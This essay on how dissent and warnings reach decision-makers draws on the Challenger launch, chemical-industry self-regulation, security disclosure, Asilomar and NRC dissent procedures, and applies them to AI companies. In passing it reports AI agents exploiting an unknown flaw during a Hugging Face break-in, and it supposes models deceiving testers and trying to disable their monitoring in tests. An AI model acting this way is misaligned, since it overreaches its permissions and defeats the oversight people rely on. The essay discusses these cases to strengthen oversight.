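The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch the evening before.

The engineers were worried because the forecast for the morning of the launch was 26°F (−3°C), and cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, with the rings at about 53°F (12°C), soot had got past the first ring.

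The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* follows their objection through that night:

1. At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers presented their data to NASA by telephone conference. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F.
2. NASA's booster managers objected. One said he was "appalled", though he added that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, said Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring at 75°F.
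3. At about 10:30 Thiokol muted its line for a five-minute discussion, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting. A senior vice president told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision without the engineers.
4. At 11:00 Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

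NASA's managers had not heard the muted discussion, so they didn't know that the engineers still objected. The officials above them knew even less:

| NASA official | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy, booster manager | Thiokol's whole presentation and its change of mind |
| Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss | The same. He decided not to tell the next level up |
| William Lucas, director of the centre where both worked | Some people at Thiokol had objected, but the matter was settled |
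| Arnold Aldrich, head of the shuttle programme | Nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Nothing about the objection |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing about the objection |

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. They could easily have told him about the O-rings on that call, but they didn't. Mulloy later explained that the cold didn't violate any launch rule, so managers at his level could decide. Lucas told the Commission that reporting to Aldrich wasn't his job. Thomas said he wouldn't have launched if he had known.

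The Commission learned about the telephone conference from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. McDonald had kept arguing for a delay after his company gave in. The Commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely to go ahead if the people making the final decision had known all the facts.

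Lund explained that he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Normally Thiokol had to prove to NASA that the boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the engineers couldn't. When someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he had none. There was so little data from cold launches that whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

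The sociologist Diane Vaughan found from records of the Challenger accident that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had begun studying the accident because she thought it was a typical case of misconduct, in which managers broke rules to meet a schedule. In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that following the rules was part of the problem, because it convinced staff that they had done everything possible for safety.

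Vaughan calls the process behind the accident the normalization of deviance. For years, each time engineers saw damaged rings, they studied the damage, made a repair or found a reason to accept it, and the next shuttle came back safely. They came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them. NASA's senior officials relied on the engineers' reports, so they accepted the damage too. Vaughan attributes the officials' failure to intervene to "structural secrecy, not individual secrecy", meaning that the way NASA divided its work hid how serious the problem was, without anyone trying to hide it.

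Her account explains the years before the accident very well, and it fits Mulloy's defence that no rule required him to call Aldrich. But it shouldn't excuse everyone. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had played down the joint problems in briefings and reports to management, and Reinartz could have told his superior about the two-hour argument.

NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for years, and NASA had come to accept it. In 2003 a piece damaged Columbia's wing during launch. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage and managers refused. The shuttle broke up on its return and seven more people died. NASA had changed many of its procedures after Challenger, including letting engineers take part in every stage of the review before a launch, but its safety offices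 still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

### A code without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The company's own inspectors had found serious hazards there two years earlier. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company, and by 1990 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980.

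The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to join. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a member, but by 2000 it had never done so for breaking the programme's code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, because it often limits how far rivals can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

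Outsiders could check whether the programme worked only because the government had made factories publish their toxic chemical emissions since 1987. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used these figures for 3,606 facilities over ten years. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size in its part of the industry would normally emit.

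Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also cut their pollution more slowly than non-members did, relative to similar plants. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership as a "smoke screen" because it made them look as responsible as the best members.

The study is good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress on pollution, but weak evidence that it slowed them down. Members and non-members could differ in ways the data didn't capture, so King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. The difference was then no longer statistically significant, though few companies joined or left during those years, so this test had little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier.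 The whole industry, including companies outside the programme, cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period.

Two later studies, both published in 2013 by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. Members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution, which agrees with King and Lenox, but had far fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code may work best where companies would bear the losses from a failure themselves.

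The industry also changed the programme. In 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted the trade association as saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system, and that outsiders would check its new security rules. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later wrote that successful programmes often use such third parties, and that they rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. The nuclear industry's institute, which was backed by a regulator, met both conditions.

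### Which of these could happen at an AI company?

Frontier AI companies are unlikely to copy the "Frank Statement", because several already say their products could be catastrophic. A company that has put this in its prospectus can't easily deny it later. But it could lie about something narrower, such as whether it monitors all its tests. It could also do what Exxon did and sound less worried than its own forecasters. Jacob Coxon accused AI executives of doing much the same by hiding their fear from the press.

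If an AI company misled people in this way, outsiders would find it harder to notice. University researchers discovered the link between smoking and cancer without help from the tobacco companies, and academic climate models were as good as Exxon's. But nobody outside an AI company can test a model it hasn't released, so its test logs are more like Thiokol's data on O-rings, which very few people had seen.

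Challenger is the closest comparison in other ways too. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but, by the company's account, its leaders didn't understand what the signs meant. This is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The comparison is imperfect because the two employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring did reach executives. Their warning failed anyway, so better reporting channels wouldn't have been enough.

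AI companies' voluntary promises have some of the weaknesses of Responsible Care. The companies write their own safety frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them, although California's SB 53 now gives the state some power to enforce them. Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies today. Their method relied on thousands of plants that all had to report the same chemicals. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and there is no agreed measure of their safety.

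A company that warns the world about AI may still not be open about its own mistakes. Suppose a company says publicly that one in ten of its models may have a dangerous hidden fault, and a tester then finds such a fault in the model that a hospital is using. The chance that the hospital's model is faulty has gone from 10% to nearly 100%. The public warning is still true, but the hospital needs a report about its own model to learn of the change.

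A report of a particular fault can also harm the company more than a general warning, because it can stop a launch and embarrass the manager who approved the model. A general warning doesn't delay any product, and it applies to competitors as much as to the company itself. An honest executive could give the warning every week and still hope that the fault turns out to be minor. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is an example.

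NASA was candid about the general danger. Since 1982, its own documents had listed the booster joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. But the engineers' objection still did not reach Aldrich.

General warnings could even make a particular fault easier to overlook. Vaughan points out that problems were so common on the shuttle that damaged O-rings didn't look like a sign of danger. Similarly, staff who expect models to misbehave may not be alarmed when one does. A company could check for this by having its testers write down, before each test, what would make them stop, and then counting how often they continued anyway. NASA had a similar restriction on the O-rings from July 1985, and Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row before Challenger.

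## How can a company protect secrets and still let dangers be discussed?

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had nowhere to take their objection once their managers overruled it. People in software security, genetics and nuclear regulation have developed ways to get a warning past a reluctant manager or company without publishing every secret behind it. Staff at AI companies asked for something similar in 2024 and so far have only part of it.

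### Deadlines in computer security

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program has an awkward choice. If she tells only the company that makes the program, it may do nothing. If she publishes the flaw, attackers can use it before anyone has fixed it. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. She reports the flaw privately to the company and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, which has become a common choice.
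2. The company writes a fix and sends it to users.
3. She publishes the details, often a few weeks later so that users have time to install the fix.
4. If the company misses the deadline, she publishes anyway.

The threat of publication seems to make companies fix security flaws sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues studied records from a security website and from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of such flaws. They estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day, disclosure would raise it to about 2.5%, and the median wait would fall from 69 days to 27. Disclosure wasn't random, so part of the difference may come from flaws that companies would have fixed quickly anyway.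 Project Zero's own figures also show fixes getting faster, from an average of about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

Publication also helps attackers, because many users install fixes late or never. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 15 months of data. In about nine of those months, attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them.

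AI makes a 90-day deadline harder to defend. The deadline works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, but OpenAI's agents found and used an unknown flaw by themselves on their way to Hugging Face. If outsiders have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw each day, they have about a 9% chance over 90 days. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, the total is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30 days. A fix can also reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the new version of the program with the old, and AI speeds up that comparison. Shorter deadlines would help, and AI can help companies meet them by writing fixes, but short deadlines would be hardest on volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time.

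In 2025, Project Zero began trying a policy of publishing the product's name and the deadline, but no technical details, about a week after it reports a flaw. Attackers learn roughly where to look, but users learn that a fix should be coming and can complain if it doesn't arrive.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for flaws in AI models. It would include standard report forms, legal protection for outside testers who act in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every affected company, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. But some AI flaws have no fix. If a model tends to deceive its testers, the company may not know how to stop it within 90 days or at all, so a deadline can at most make the company admit the problem.

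The system also depends on the finder's independence. A security researcher usually works outside the company and owes it no secrecy, but an employee who gave her own employer 90 days before going public would be threatening to break her contract.

### A pause announced by scientists

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to ones that live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and spread. Berg put off the experiment.

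In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The following February, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with a few lawyers and some journalists. The scientists replaced the pause with graded precautions, which required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 rules on these precautions. No scientist is known to have broken the pause, which delayed some kinds of research by about seven months.

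Critics thought the scientists had kept too much control. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Scholars such as Sheila Jasanoff have argued that this reduced the question of what society wanted from genetics to one of laboratory safety, which scientists could answer by themselves.

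The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a more democratic method in 1976. It voted for a pause on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel, none of whom worked in the field, recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. The scientists at Asilomar could therefore probably have shared the decision with the public without losing their research.

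The Berg letter warned the public about a type of experiment without exposing any particular laboratory, so it is a poor model for reporting misconduct. It would also be hard to repeat in AI, because most of the scientists worked at universities and had no employer's product to protect. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should act early, because once company scientists dominate a field it will be too late. The July 2026 statement by AI company staff, *Pacing the Frontier*, was closer to a request than a pause, since its signatories continued their work.

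### Dissent on the record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its own staff formally challenge a decision by filing a "differing professional opinion". In a July 2023 directive, the NRC (2023) set out the procedure as follows:

1. The employee normally talks to her managers first. If that fails, she fills in a form explaining the agency's position, her own view, how serious the danger is, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change its mind. She may suggest experts to review it.
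2. A programme manager decides within 10 business days whether to accept the case, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
3. The agency appoints a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, including one from her list if she provided one. They should have no authority over her, and as far as possible they should not have helped to form the position she is challenging.
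4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her, investigates, and reports within 75 business days.
5. A senior official decides within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. He doesn't have to follow the panel's advice.
6. She has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The goal for a decision on the appeal is 77 business days.

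The time limits are goals, and they add up to 27 weeks, or about 45 with an appeal. The procedure's biggest weakness is that the official who decides in step 5 normally runs the office that made the original decision.

When the case closes, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file without her name, but management decides whether to publish it. If her objection concerns a document that is going to the commissioners, staff must attach the file to that document. A similar rule at NASA would have brought the engineers' objection to the Challenger launch to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme and never heard about it.

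Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The public learned of his objection more than a year later, when the Associated Press revealed it in August 2014. The NRC rejected his appeal the next month.

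### Do the NRC's staff trust it?

The NRC's staff trust the procedure more than they used to, but many still think it is risky. The agency's enforcement office studied the fear of reprisal, and Dave Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, obtained the study through a public records request. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains survey results going back to 1994. In that year, only 25% of staff thought the climate for using the procedure was favourable, and some called filing a dissent "suicidal to your career". The share who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

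In the 2015 survey, about 62% of employees said they were willing to use one of the agency's two formal dissent procedures (the other is for objections to drafts). About 15% said they weren't, and 82% of those cited the possible consequences, so roughly one employee in eight admitted being deterred by fear. The true share is probably higher, because undecided employees weren't asked for their reasons. About a third of all staff believed the procedures harm careers.

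The evidence that dissent harms careers is weaker. The inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found in 2010 that several people had received lower performance ratings just after objecting to a draft, but couldn't establish that the objection was the reason. The study concluded that the data didn't conclusively show widespread reprisal. Lochbaum (2018) was much harsher in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* and went further than the numbers allow. But the study itself treats perception as being as important as reality, and employees who expect punishment keep quiet whether or not they are right.

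The other main complaint is that the procedures are slow. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from staff, managers and outsiders, and the agency's own records confirmed that cases took too long. In March 2026 the NRC revised the programme to reduce the time spent on each case, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). An NRC official told the magazine that "many of these issues are not all that safety significant". Former NRC commissioners and staff had told Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, that the agency should keep hearing dissent but spend less effort on minor cases and settle more of them early. This is sensible as long as the person whose decision is being challenged doesn't judge whether the case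 is minor.

The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should be able to state their views and get a formal answer. A company should aim for procedures that sometimes change decisions, because one that never did would mainly be useful for making critics feel heard.

When employees put their dissents in writing, outsiders can at least ask for them, which they can't do with objections raised only in conversation. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur gave the NRC 15 days to hand over every formal staff dissent about its current rewrite of nuclear safety rules, and management's replies.

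An AI company could copy most of this without giving up any secrets, since every step before publication happens inside the organisation. It could also appoint an ombudsman, an official who helps settle complaints informally and doesn't report to the managers involved. Harrison found that NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer all had one, and recommended that the NRC appoint one. Pfizer has plenty of trade secrets, so having secrets needn't prevent an AI company from appointing an ombudsman.

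### The Right to Warn letter

The NRC's procedure keeps a dispute inside the organisation, so it is little use to employees who distrust its leaders. Such employees wrote the June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. Three of the best-known scientists in AI, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

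The signatories argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not. They asked companies to accept four principles, of which two are now partly in place:

| Principle | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism about risk, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Partly met. OpenAI released most former staff, and Anthropic promised not to use such clauses to stop safety concerns |
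| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | Partly met. California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but it doesn't have to reach an independent organisation |
| A culture in which staff may raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets | Uneven. Anthropic's staff speak quite freely, while OpenAI's October dismissals worried many |
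| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Not met. No frontier company is known to have agreed |

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected strongly to the fourth principle. He argued that confidential information from a frontier company can be dangerous even if someone releases it with good intentions, and that the letter would let safety staff disclose it whenever they judged it right. He also thought the letter would hurt safety staff, because colleagues would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

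The letter is more careful than Achiam's objection suggests. It tells staff to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and to use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. But it doesn't define an adequate process or say when one has failed, so in practice the employee would decide both. Achiam was right about that gap. Security researchers avoid much of this problem by setting a disclosure date in advance. A company could promise that if the board had not answered a concern within 60 days, the employee could take it to a named outside body. She would not have to judge whether the process had failed, and the secret would go to one organisation before anyone considered telling the public.

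His point about meetings is harder to answer. If managers stop telling safety staff about problems, a right to publish those problems is of little use. Managers will probably withhold less when the outside body can keep secrets, because they then have less to fear from letting a safety researcher into a meeting.

### Proposals since 2025

The most popular reform would protect employees who report a serious danger even if it breaks no law, as Senator Grassley's bill would. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. They also point out that Congress passed its main whistleblower laws for finance only after disasters, one after Enron collapsed and one after the 2008 crisis. Lawmakers already know how AI companies have kept staff quiet, so they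 could act before a disaster. Such a law would lead to some false alarms, but a government office can investigate a report without publishing it.

A second proposal would protect staff who talk to outside evaluators, but only those on an official list, since anyone can start such an organisation. Britain already has a list like this for whistleblowers in general. Most of the organisations on it are regulators, but it also includes the NSPCC, a children's charity, for concerns about child welfare. A list for AI could require evaluators to have good security, owe the company a duty of secrecy, and take no money from its rivals. An evaluator's employees could still leak secrets, and a government could remove an evaluator from the list because it disliked the evaluator's criticism.

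Some lawmakers want to pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting fines, as the SEC does. These rewards may be too small for AI. A 30% share of the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. If the danger was legal, there would be no fine to share. Rewards would work better alongside much larger penalties, but these would also give employees a reason to wait while a small violation grew into one with a larger fine.

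Independent advice is the easiest reform to introduce, and it doesn't need a new law. An employee who is unsure whether a test result is alarming can't easily ask an outside expert without revealing it. AIWI, an AI whistleblowing group, runs Third Opinion, a service that helps insiders put questions to experts without including confidential information. Psst, a nonprofit, lets people store their concerns in an encrypted digital safe and looks for others with the same concern, so that nobody has to come forward alone. Matching people this way could work well at a company with thousands of staff, but it would help less when only four people have seen a result.

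### One misreported test

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 30 days. Its draft safety report says the model tried to switch off its monitoring software in 2 of 400 test runs, or 0.5%. A researcher discovers that the testing team left out another 20 runs as technical errors, and that the model tried to switch off the monitoring in 18 of them. If those runs count, the rate is 20 out of 420, or nearly 5%. Her manager says the test software was broken in those runs, and he may be right.

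Her report would go to a different place under each arrangement. In the table, we assume that each arrangement works as designed and that she reports on day 0.

| Arrangement | Who gets the report | What the public learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security-style deadline | The company | That someone disputes a safety test, and later the details | Day 7, then day 90 at the latest |
| A public letter like Berg's | Scientists at every company, and the public | That companies may be leaving failures out of their tests, but nothing about this model | Probably months later |
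| Formal dissent like the NRC's | A three-person panel, then a senior manager | Nothing, unless management publishes the file | After about day 189, or day 318 with an appeal |
| The Right to Warn principles | The board, a regulator and an independent organisation | Whatever she thinks is necessary, if they fail to act | When she decides they have failed |
| An approved evaluator | The evaluator | The corrected figure, if the evaluator may publish it | Possibly before day 30 |

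Most of these procedures are too slow for the launch. Under the 90-day deadline, customers would use the model for two months before they saw the evidence. The NRC's informal settlement process would end around day 28, leaving two days to correct the report before the launch. If no settlement was reached, the company could launch on time while the panel was still reading the logs. Filing a dissent at the NRC doesn't by itself suspend the decision, and it doesn't excuse the employee from helping to carry it out.

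The company could fix this with a rule that it won't launch a model while a dispute about one of its safety tests is open. A stubborn employee could then delay a launch by filing one objection after another, so someone outside the testing team would need to reject weak ones within a day or two. In this case, an evaluator with access to the logs could check whether the software had failed, repair it and repeat the 20 runs, perhaps within a week. She wouldn't need the model's weights or the company's training methods.

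The arrangements also differ in what happens if the researcher is wrong. With a security-style deadline, the public would hear on day 7 that someone disputed the test, and some would remember the accusation long after the company had cleared itself. A letter like Berg's would cast suspicion on every company over a fault in one company's software. If an evaluator repeated the runs and the model did not interfere with its monitoring, the researcher would know within days that her manager had been right, and the company could launch on schedule.
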